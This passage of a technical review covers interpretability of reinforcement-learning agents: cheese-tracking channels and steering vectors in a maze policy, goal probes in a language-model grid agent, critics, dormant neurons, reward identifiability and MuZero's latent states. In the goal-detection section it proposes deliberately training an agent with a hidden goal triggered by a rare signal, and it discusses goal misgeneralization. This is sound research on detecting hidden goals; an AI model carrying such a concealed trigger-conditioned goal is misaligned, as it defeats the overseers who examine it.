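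In this version, going to the top right was never quite enough to earn the reward, because the agent still had to find the cheese among up to 25 squares. A commenter on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the 2023 post by Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues that first described the experiments, uses this to argue against the common view that training selects a single goal that maximises reward. Pursuing the cheese wherever it was would have earned full reward, but this network doesn't do that either.

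To find out what decides between cheese and corner, Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner parted at some "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A logistic regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, and a greater distance made success less likely in each case:

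- **From the cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line.** Without this distance, accuracy fell to 75.9%.
- **From the decision square to the cheese, in steps.** Without it, accuracy was 81.9%.
- **From the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.** Without it, accuracy was 81.7%.

The effect of the last distance is unexpected, because a straight line can pass through walls and only the number of steps should matter to an agent that maximises discounted reward. Mini and colleagues infer that visual closeness to cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weaker than for the other two distances. When they repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the weight on straight-line distance was zero in three networks and had the opposite sign in a fourth, while the other two weights were negative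 in all 13.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues. The behaviour fits that description, but it would also fit a single learned rule that gives cheese less weight the farther it is from its usual place.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations. The researchers moved the cheese, looked at the activation maps, and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it. Channel 55 is the clearest example.

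They tested these channels by patching in their activations from a second maze and checking whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying their activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the action. Over 200 mazes, the action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different one.

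The 11% shows that the channels also carry something else. A second measurement, the average change in action probabilities over all squares of 30 mazes, shows this more clearly.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location matters when replacing the cheese channels but not when replacing random channels. But even when the location stays the same, replacing the cheese channels changes behaviour more than replacing random ones. This may be partly because the researchers picked channels with a large influence on the output.

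### Redirecting the agent with one number

If the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, putting a false location in them should redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They chose the value by hand on one maze.

To measure the effect over whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

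P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct steps along the direct route. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

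These figures can be high even when the agent rarely completes the route, so they are not success rates. Suppose a route has ten steps, and the agent takes nine of them with probability 0.99 but makes the remaining turn with probability 0.05. The agent completes the route less than 5% of the time, yet P is 0.73. The measure is better for comparing methods than for judging how reliably any of them works.

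The agent is much harder to redirect to squares far from its habitual route. When the researchers edited the seven most effective channels together, P averaged about 0.9 for squares on the path to the top right corner and fell below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. The edit still made distant squares more likely destinations than they were without it. In the comments on the original post, one of the researchers guessed that redirection in the largest mazes would succeed 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but had not run the test.

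### Cheese and top-right vectors

The second way of steering the agent doesn't require knowing which channels matter. The researchers run the network twice with the mouse at the starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference is the cheese vector, which they subtract from the activations at every later step.

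Suppose the layer had only two activations, with values (4, 1) at the starting square when there is cheese and (1, 1) when there is not. The cheese vector is (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0). Subtracting it at the starting square gives exactly the activations without cheese. After the mouse moves, the activations might be (5, 2), which the edit changes to (2, 2). Without cheese, they might have been (1.5, 2) at that square, so the edited network may behave much as it would without cheese, but this is not guaranteed.

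In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, while random numbers of similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent. Adding the vector had no effect. Grietzer suggested that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. This would explain why adding it had no effect, since the network already detects the cheese and a stronger signal changes nothing. The suggestion also fits the findings that the vector works in a different maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its original position, and that subtracting it often produces the same behaviour as deleting the cheese from the image. In a few mazes the behaviour differs, so the explanation is incomplete.

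In March 2023, Turner built a top-right vector based on Grietzer's observation that the agent is more strongly drawn to the top right when an open path reaches the extreme corner. The vector is the agent's activations for a maze with such a path minus its activations for the original maze. Adding it to the activations sent the agent to the corner in mazes where it had previously stopped short, but had no effect in some small mazes. Subtracting it did nothing, which Turner could not explain. The vector often worked in other mazes too, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

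Turner also tried the cheese vector on the networks trained with other cheese regions. It worked on nearly all of them, though the result for the 2×2 region was doubtful. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove.

### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of the network's representation of its goal. A commenter on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* objected that channel 55 may encode a belief about where the cheese is. Changing that belief would change where the agent goes without changing its goal, just as a person who wants coffee will walk somewhere else after hearing that the café has moved.

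The researchers replied that "motivation" has to consist of simple computations at some level. They define it as whatever part of the network attracts the agent to a target that moves with the cheese, so it includes the location signal. They also noted that the channels have different functions. Editing channel 42, for example, steers the agent only in some parts of the maze, so each channel might feed a slightly different cheese-seeking computation.

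The dispute is partly about words, but the two readings lead to different predictions about how well editing activations can control an agent. If the activations encode a belief about where the cheese is, then, as the commenter argued, changing them won't reliably determine what a capable agent does. The maze results favour this reading. Edited activations far from the route to the corner often fail to attract the agent, and so does real cheese in those places. If the activations encoded the agent's chosen destination, editing them should attract it more reliably.

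Evidence from the last convolutional layer of the same network supports the same conclusion. Several channels there signal a direction to move. When the total activation of channel 121, one of these, exceeded 30 in mazes with the cheese in its usual region, the cheese almost always lay upwards, and the agent went up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the channel passed the same threshold, the agent still went up about 95% of the time, but the cheese usually lay in another direction. In a closed-loop test on 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting this channel to zero increased how often the agent reached the cheese from 40% to 52%. So the middle layer can mark the cheese correctly while a later layer directs the agent away from it. The computation between these layers is the better place to look for a goal, but nobody has traced it.

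To separate belief from goal more directly, researchers could train an agent in mazes where the wall colour shows whether cheese earns a reward or a penalty, and then place a false cheese signal at some square. If the signal encodes the cheese's location, the agent should approach the square when cheese is rewarded and avoid it when cheese is penalised. If the signal encodes a destination, the agent should approach in both cases. Activations that change with the wall colour while the cheese stays put would be candidates for the goal itself. Neither Mini and colleagues nor Turner reports such an experiment, and it can't be run on the existing agents because cheese was always rewarded in their training.

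### An agent with four targets

Researchers later trained a network with five convolutional layers on the Procgen game Heist, which has several targets. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. In a test maze with no locks and one item in each of four arms, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

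The researchers found no equivalent of the cheese channels. They put each item in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the activations as the agent approached. The same channels responded to all four items, at different average levels. Sparse autoencoders trained on two of the layers didn't separate the items either.

The agent's choice of target seems to depend on regions of negative activation in the fourth convolutional layer. These regions cover the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and they fade towards zero as it collects the items there. When the researchers set the activations to zero over three arms of the test maze, the agent always went to the fourth, even though every path was still open. Swapping the items around made no difference, so this mechanism depends on location rather than on which item is there. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough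 to produce the effect.

A cruder edit, shifting every activation in the layer by the same amount, also worked. Adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. According to the researchers, activations rise as the game progresses, so a positive shift imitates a later stage, when the blue key is already gone. They couldn't explain the red-key result.

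This could be a change in the network's goal alone, since all the items remain visible, or a change in its beliefs about which item is which. If the network identifies items by a channel's average level, shifting every level might make the green key look like the blue one. The fading regions are similarly ambiguous because a collected key also disappears from the image. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one network.

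### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked similar questions about GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model receives a text map of a grid and instructions to reach a goal square, one move at a time. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

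Objects that only looked useful did affect the model. With a key in the grid but no door to open, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Di Langosco and colleagues had trained a small agent with a similar attraction to keys. It was rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went on collecting all of them before opening the remaining chests.

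Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations before it began its written reasoning. On 11×11 grids, a probe with one hidden layer identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The reconstructed maps were blurred, but they usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. Probes also recovered some of the coming moves. They predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, while accuracy on the whole map fell from 75% to 60%. The study also probed for the distance to the goal, and the probe for future moves closely estimated how many steps the model would take.

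The study's most useful idea is to judge each move against the decoded map as well as the real one. A wrong move may be sensible for an agent that is mistaken about where things are. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% on average were optimal on the decoded map. This comparison would separate mistaken beliefs from a lack of interest in the goal, which can't be done from behaviour alone. However, the figure needs a baseline, because two of the four moves often lead towards the goal on a fairly open grid, so many wrong moves would be optimal on a wrong map by chance. Scoring the same moves against maps with the agent and goal displaced at random would show how many.

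It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes read. Patching a single layer at the positions the probes used did not change the model's moves. Patching changed them only when applied to all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or the tokens just before the answer. The causal evidence for the cheese channels is stronger, because editing them changes where the agent goes.

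### Testing methods for detecting goals

Maze agents could serve as test cases for methods meant to find goals inside a network, much as the Sokoban agent does for methods that detect search. The experimenter knows the reward and the training mazes, so they can list the goals that fit both and build new mazes in which those goals lead in different directions. A method would have to predict from the activations which way the agent will turn. For the network that Mini and colleagues studied, it should beat the 82.4% accuracy of predictions made from three distances without access to the network.

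A blind comparison would be a harder test. Di Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks with the same reward but varied the region where the cheese could appear, and only some of the networks pursue cheese outside the corner. An experimenter could give researchers the unlabelled networks and only mazes with cheese in the corner square, where all the agents should behave alike, and ask which networks would pursue cheese elsewhere. Watching the agents would not help, so the researchers would have to examine the networks' internals to find the answer.

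Researchers can't tell what a network learned from its reward alone, since these 15 networks had the same reward and learned different things. They have to infer it from behaviour in new mazes, so a method gets no credit in this test for finding a goal that the agent never acts on. Researchers could deliberately create an agent with such a goal by training it to seek cheese except when a rare signal appears, then withholding the signal from whoever examines the network.

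The cheese channels were also easy to find because the researchers already suspected that cheese mattered and could move it around the maze. In Heist, adding a few more targets was enough that searching the network for one channel per target would have found nothing.

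## Value networks and the effects of training by reward

The maze studies looked for a goal in the layers that lead to the agent's actions. Another place to look is the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state. However, this estimate combines everything that affects future reward into a single number, and the policy isn't always consistent with it.

### What a critic learns

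Training moves the critic's estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), which is called the temporal-difference target. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the only reward in a maze is 10 for reaching the exit. When the agent first reaches the exit, the estimate for the last square before it moves towards 10. On later visits, the estimate for the square before that moves towards 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, the next towards 9.8, and so on. For a square twenty steps before the last one, the value is 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2.

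Along this route, value depends only on distance. It falls from 10 to about 6 over a distance of 50 steps, and a straight line accounts for more than 99% of the variation. A linear probe for distance to the exit would therefore succeed even if the network represented only value. Taufeeque and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted probes to the Sokoban agent's value output. The probes probably measured the number of squares the agent had yet to step on, which almost determines the value.

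A probe can also read distance from any representation that preserves the goal's position. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a nonlinear distance probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a learned representation of the goal in a simulated maze, and it did equally well on the goal's raw coordinates and on a random projection. A better experiment would train an agent in mazes where the exit gives a reward of either 10 or 5 and the wall colour shows which. Changing the colour from the one for 10 to the one for 5 should halve a signal for value but leave a signal for distance unchanged.

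Some critics are too inaccurate to be worth interpreting. A common check is explained variance, 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G), where G is the actual return and V is the critic's prediction. A perfect critic scores 1 and a constant guess scores 0. *T1* (2026), which describes training language models to work in a computer terminal, reports an increase from −39 to 0.11 after a change in the critic's learning rate. At −39, the variance of the errors was forty times that of the returns. According to *Le Critique* (2026), training language models without a critic often works better than training them with a poorly fitted one.

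A critic can accurately predict the final outcome without assessing the latest step. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model's critic learned to predict whether the final answer would be correct, but its estimate did not fall at the step that introduced an error.

### Changing the state and watching the value

Researchers can find out what a critic responds to by changing one thing in a state and comparing the outputs. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each of 22 achievements, once per episode, and gains or loses 0.1 with each point of health. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method designed to limit how far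 each update changes the policy.

Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. For each test state, the researchers compared four versions: with a diamond, the pickaxe, both, or neither. The version with both had the highest value in 95.61% of cases, whereas a random ranking would put it first 25% of the time. For iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%.

This ordering alone doesn't establish that the critic has learned the rule, because a critic that added one amount for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would also rate the combination highest. Stronger evidence would be that a diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe. Another result suggests that it does. Swapping in an inventory from late in the game lowered the value in 89.1% of tests, so having a pickaxe without a diamond probably lowers a state's value. The critic seems to use the inventory as a record of rewards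 already collected, which makes sense because this agent has no memory.

The values also help explain why the agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava. In 71.84% of those cases, the estimated value was negative just before. Losing a health point and regaining it ten steps later gives −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01, while dying in lava carries no penalty. After the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped doing this and did better on the two hardest achievements. The change fits their explanation, though a penalty for dying would probably discourage walking into lava whatever the cause.

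Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit model of the world. Their tests show that the critic's output depends on the right combinations of objects, but a critic could learn those combinations without predicting what happens next.

### Why the policy and the critic need different information

Two states can require the same action but have different values. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, a Procgen game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. Two levels start with the same arrangement of objects on different backgrounds, and the agent should go right in both. A trained agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50, so at γ = 0.99 the starting states have values of about 7.9 and 6.1. The arrangement doesn't show which level is longer, but a critic can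 memorise that the black background belongs to the short level and the blue one to the long level.

The estimated value rose almost linearly through a Ninja level in an agent trained on 200 levels, as if the network had memorised the number of steps left, but not in an agent trained on 10,000 levels. Across six agents trained on different numbers of levels, those with larger value errors tended to score better on new levels. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because training on more levels makes values harder to memorise and would also improve generalisation for other reasons.

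The researchers then gave the policy its own network and trained that network to predict advantages too. An action's advantage depends less on how much of the level remains than a state's value does. On a scale where ordinary PPO with shared layers scores 100, this agent averaged 162 on new Procgen levels and 131 on training levels. In four games, a version whose policy network predicted values instead of advantages did worse on new levels, which supports the claim that learning values encourages memorisation.

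In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what the actor and critic networks represent by estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how the information in the networks' features changed when PPO agents on Procgen used separate networks instead of shared layers.

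| Information about | Policy network | Critic network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The return from the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

Their toy example of an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line shows why the two differ. The policy only has to distinguish "accept" from "reject", and the current choice gives no information about the next one. The critic has to predict how much reward the remaining parts will bring, which depends on the level. An ideal representation for the critic might not contain enough information to decide whether to accept the current part.

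The 37% increase in the policy network is surprising because nothing trained that network to predict value. Garcin and colleagues traced it to the data. The critic's estimates influence the policy updates, and the resulting agents collected observations that contained more information about value. The share of this information that the policy network extracted did not change significantly. When researchers probe two agents on their own games, a difference between the agents may therefore come from the games. Testing both agents on the same states avoids this problem.

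### What sharing layers does

Sharing layers saves computation, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that features good for predicting returns may be poor for choosing actions. In experiments by Garcin and colleagues, separate networks outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier experiments in which simply separating the networks made training much worse, apparently because the critic's errors give the shared layers a steadier training signal than the policy's. Differences in the training set-up may explain these conflicting results.

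The effect of sharing layers also depends on how often the agent receives rewards. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found that sharing layers made PPO more stable in two Atari games with frequent rewards but ruined the policy in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. When they randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, one of the first two games, sharing became harmful there too.

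AlphaZero's policy and value heads share layers, so a chess concept in those layers that predicts the network's evaluation may not affect its choice of moves. The effect on the policy needs a separate test, such as an edit to the network like the one that made the CoinRun agent blind to buzzsaws.

The two outputs can point to different goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a CoinRun agent that was allowed to pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin was during training, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Adding a coin to the image made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate.

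### Moving targets and dormant neurons

An image classifier usually trains on fixed images with fixed labels. An agent's training data change whenever its policy changes, because the new policy visits different states. Its value targets also change whenever the estimated value of the next state, V(s′), changes, even if the state and reward stay the same.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that more and more neurons become inactive under these conditions. They give each neuron i the score

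sᵢ = mean |hᵢ| / average of mean |h| over the layer

where h is a neuron's activation. If the average for the layer is 2 and one neuron's mean is 0.04, its score is 0.02. The neuron counts as dormant if the score is at or below a chosen threshold, which ranged from 0 to 0.1 in their experiments.

Two controls separated the effect of changing targets from that of changing data. In an image classifier, the share of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed but jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. In an agent trained on a fixed set of recorded games, dormant neurons still accumulated, but not when the researchers replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones. Changing targets therefore seem to be the main cause. In Norton's Pong agents, a large constant offset in a layer's inputs also silenced units.

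Removing the dormant neurons during training did not affect the agent's performance, but a network with many of them learned poorly. When Sokar and colleagues trained such a network to imitate a strong agent, it got worse over time, while a freshly initialised network kept improving. Their remedy, ReDo, gives dormant neurons new input weights and sets their output weights to zero, which lets the neurons learn again while leaving the network's current output almost unchanged. ReDo improved average scores across 17 Atari games.

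### Falling rank and loss of plasticity

Neurons can also stay active but carry overlapping information. Feature rank measures this by counting the dimensions needed to account for 99% of the variation in a layer. Suppose four dimensions contribute 100, 9, 1 and 0.25 to the total variation. The first two account for 98.9% and the first three for 99.8%, so the rank is 3.

Moalla and colleagues found that the rank of PPO's policy features eventually fell in five of six Atari games and seven of eight robot-control set-ups. In some games the policy then collapsed, with every neuron in the last hidden layer dead and the network giving the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state.

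PPO's limit on policy changes doesn't prevent this because it applies to each state separately. Suppose only one feature is left, with a value of 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and two actions each start with a probability of 50% in both states. An update that raises the first action's probability to 55% in x, a relative increase of 10%, raises it to 60% in y, a relative increase of 20%. If the limit is 10%, training on x pushes the policy change in y past it. Penalizing changes to the features reduced the problem.

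These networks also lost plasticity, the ability to fit new targets. The researchers trained saved copies to match a randomly initialised network and found that this became harder as training went on, especially around the collapse. Such problems don't always show in the score. *AltNet* (2025) reports that in another type of agent, the number of inactive neurons grew and rank fell while performance still looked stable.

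The causes of plasticity loss remain unsettled. *SingularClip* (2026) shows that in some networks, doubling all the weights halves the effective learning rate, so learning slows as the weights grow, independently of any dead neurons. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises runaway value estimates, because learning targets with a large offset is particularly damaging. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) notes that existing remedies mostly work without explaining why plasticity declines.

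The usual warning signs of plasticity loss are also unreliable. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites constructed cases in which dormancy, feature rank and weight size are all misleading. In *Stagnant Neuron* (2026), reset methods for multi-agent systems worked better when they chose neurons by a criterion other than dormancy.

### Which effects make a network harder to interpret

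Sokar et al. and Moalla et al. measured learning and play, so any effect on interpretability is an inference. Complete collapse destroys information, because no probe can distinguish states using a layer whose activations are the same in all of them. A moderate fall in rank is harder to judge, because the network may have lost useful distinctions or only irrelevant ones.

Loss of plasticity harms further learning, but it doesn't make the computation in a finished network harder to interpret. It could still affect experiments that retrain the network, such as tests of whether it can relearn a skill after an ablation.

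Fully dormant neurons make a network easier to describe because researchers can ignore them, but they can distort ablation controls. If a researcher compares ablating one labelled channel with ablating random channels, half of which are dormant, the random ablations will look harmless and the labelled channel will look unusually important. The controls should be about as active as the channel under test.

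The clearest evidence that training conditions affect interpretability comes from the CoinRun test of the diversity hypothesis, in which agents trained on few levels had fewer interpretable features. That experiment varied the number of levels and did not test the effect of training targets that move. A comparable test of that effect would train one network by reinforcement learning and another to imitate the finished agent on a fixed set of states, then ask blinded raters to label the features of both.

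### Edits that act through the environment

Changing an agent's activations can affect the next state, and so the input to every later decision, whereas changing a classifier's activations affects only one answer. If an edit causes a wrong action on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one wrong action in a 200-step episode is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An agent in an open maze can usually undo a wrong step with its next one, but a single wrong push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable.

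A closed-loop test measures an edit's overall effect but doesn't separate its direct effect on the agent's choices from the effect of reaching new states. It helps to first run the edited network on the states that the original agent visited, which measures the direct effect. The experimenter can then let both networks act from the same starting positions with the same random seeds. If the edited agent does much worse than its choices on the original states would suggest, the extra harm comes from the new states it reaches. The edit may be unsuited to those states, or the original network may fail in them too.

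Such tests are still uncommon outside small environments. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful mechanistic explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that work on language-model agents has been limited to toy environments or static settings.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour does not determine the reward it is pursuing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for varied choices. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The policy is optimal, with v as its value function, for the reward

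f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where λ is the strength of the bonus and E[v(s′)] is the expected value of the next state.

Suppose an agent in a corridor goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If v is 0 everywhere, the rewards are −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, so left has the higher immediate reward. Now let v be 10 in the room on the left and 0 elsewhere. The reward for left becomes −0.22 − 9 = −9.22, while the reward for right stays at −1.61. Going left then brings a large immediate loss, but later rewards in the room make up for it, so the agent's behaviour is the same in both cases.

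The policy leaves one number unknown for each state, the state's value, which an accurate critic would supply. But the formula can be computed with any value function, so it can't be used to detect a mismatch between the critic and the policy, such as the one in CoinRun.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to rewards that also depend on the next state. Such policies stay the same if we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, or move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. An agent that always takes a best action reveals even less about the reward, because its behaviour shows only which actions are best. The paper also proves that a reward inferred in one environment can be almost arbitrary wherever another environment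 responds differently to the same actions.

Cao and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines its reward up to a constant. This gives a theoretical reason for tests such as moving the cheese. However, the proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in both settings, and a network trained in only one of them may not.

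Even an agent with no goal can behave as if it were pursuing a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some chance fits some reward, but that reward need not be the agent's own. Behaviour also doesn't show why an agent's choices vary. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) proves that an agent given a bonus for varied choices can behave identically to one whose payoffs undergo hidden random changes.

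One response is to allow only simple goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this in a small grid world, considering only rewards for reaching a single square. It calculates the probability that a path came from pursuing such a reward rather than from an arbitrary policy. This probability was above 99.9% for a path to the wrong square and about 7% for an aimless path. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, as the paper acknowledges.

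### What is easier with agents

Agents in simulated environments are in some ways easier to study than most classifiers and language models. Researchers can restart the simulator from the same state many times, let the agent play on, and average the returns to estimate the state's true value. If the returns have a standard deviation of 3, a thousand runs give a standard error of about 0.1. Researchers can then tell whether an odd value estimate is the critic's mistake or a correct prediction of the agent's poor play.

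Because the reward and rules are known, researchers also have correct answers to test against. Naderi and colleagues could say in advance which of four Crafter states should have the highest value because they knew what mining a diamond requires and how much reward it gives. Researchers rarely have such a rule for the value of a half-finished essay. Many of these networks are also small enough to examine channel by channel and take little compute to retrain with another random seed or a different reward.

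Researchers can create an almost unlimited number of altered states, but some of them could never arise in play. When Naderi and colleagues put a late-game inventory into an early scene, they may have created a combination that was absent from the critic's training data. Checking how often similar states occur in real episodes would show which of these comparisons to trust.

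## What learned environment models contain

A critic predicts how much reward will follow from a state, but not what will happen next. Model-based agents have a separate component for that. This should make them easier to interpret, because researchers know where the predictions are and can compare them with the real environment. But the predictions of MuZero, the best-known agent of this kind, are arrays of numbers that don't have to correspond to any board or screen.

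### How MuZero looks ahead

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. It matched AlphaZero at board games without a simulator of the rules, and it also plays Atari. It has three learned functions:

1. The encoder h turns recent observations into a latent state, an array of activations that stands for the current situation: z₀ = h(observations).
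2. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: (rₖ, zₖ) = g(zₖ₋₁, aₖ).
3. The prediction function f returns a policy and a value for a latent state: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(zₖ).

MuZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does, but uses a learned dynamics function g in place of the game's rules. To examine a line three moves deep, it applies its representation function h once and g three times, without reconstructing the board position.

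Training takes a stretch of a recorded game, applies g to the next five actions, and reduces the loss

l = Σₖ [lʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(Gₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms in brackets compare the predictions with the actual reward uₖ, the game result or estimated return Gₖ, and the search's visit shares πₖ. The last term is the same as in AlphaZero's loss.

The latent states affect the bracketed terms only through these predictions. If we scramble every latent state with a reversible function φ, and change g and f to unscramble their input first, all the rewards, policies and values stay the same, and so does the prediction loss. The loss also has no term comparing z₁, the latent state that g predicts, with the one that h produces from the next real observation. The two can differ completely as long as f's predictions are correct for both.

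### Value equivalence

The principle behind this design is value equivalence. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the definition, which comes from earlier work by Grimm and colleagues. Take a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 that assign a number to each state. A model is value-equivalent of order k if, for every policy in Π and every V in 𝒱, it correctly predicts

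E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ)]

This is the expected reward over k steps plus the discounted value of the state reached. As k goes to infinity, the discounted value term vanishes, and the model only has to give the true value of every policy in Π.

A value-equivalent model can leave out a great deal, such as a lamp in a maze that flickers at random and never affects the reward. Because the definition depends on Π, the model can also be wrong about what lies behind a door that no policy in Π ever opens.

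### MuZero's latent space in a simple task

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The true state has two numbers, position and velocity, and they gave the latent state four. When they projected the latent states into three dimensions, the grid of positions and velocities was still largely recognisable, though stretched and folded. States with similar values lay close together. Some neighbouring states in the true grid were far apart in the latent space because the car cannot pass directly from one to the other. MuZero had therefore learned much of the structure of the task, although the loss does not mention position or velocity.

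The researchers then traced one successful run through the latent space twice, once by encoding every real observation with h and once by encoding only the first observation and applying g repeatedly. The two paths went through different regions. This happened repeatedly in their experiments, as one might expect, because the loss never compares the encoded states with those produced by g. A probe trained on encoded states may therefore fail on states produced by g, even if both hold the same information.

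### Errors for unfamiliar actions

Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero achieves value equivalence. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

MuZero's model made nearly perfect predictions for short sequences of actions, but its errors grew with each further step, even when the actions came from MuZero's own policy. The errors were larger for actions that MuZero was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. Such a model can't reliably help the agent improve, because it may not rate a better policy higher.

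He and colleagues also measured how useful the model was for planning. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the search depended on the model's predicted rewards. When they also replaced the policy's move probabilities with equal ones, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Planning with the policy's guidance worked much better, but in Breakout it still didn't beat the policy alone. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that the policy guides the search towards sequences that the model predicts more accurately, which partly protects the search from the model's errors.

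### Turning latent states back into boards and frames

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with an additional decoder that reconstructs the observation from the latent state, and decoded states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 imagined steps. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. In Atari games, small moving objects such as Pac-Man, the ghosts and the ball in Pong blurred sooner.

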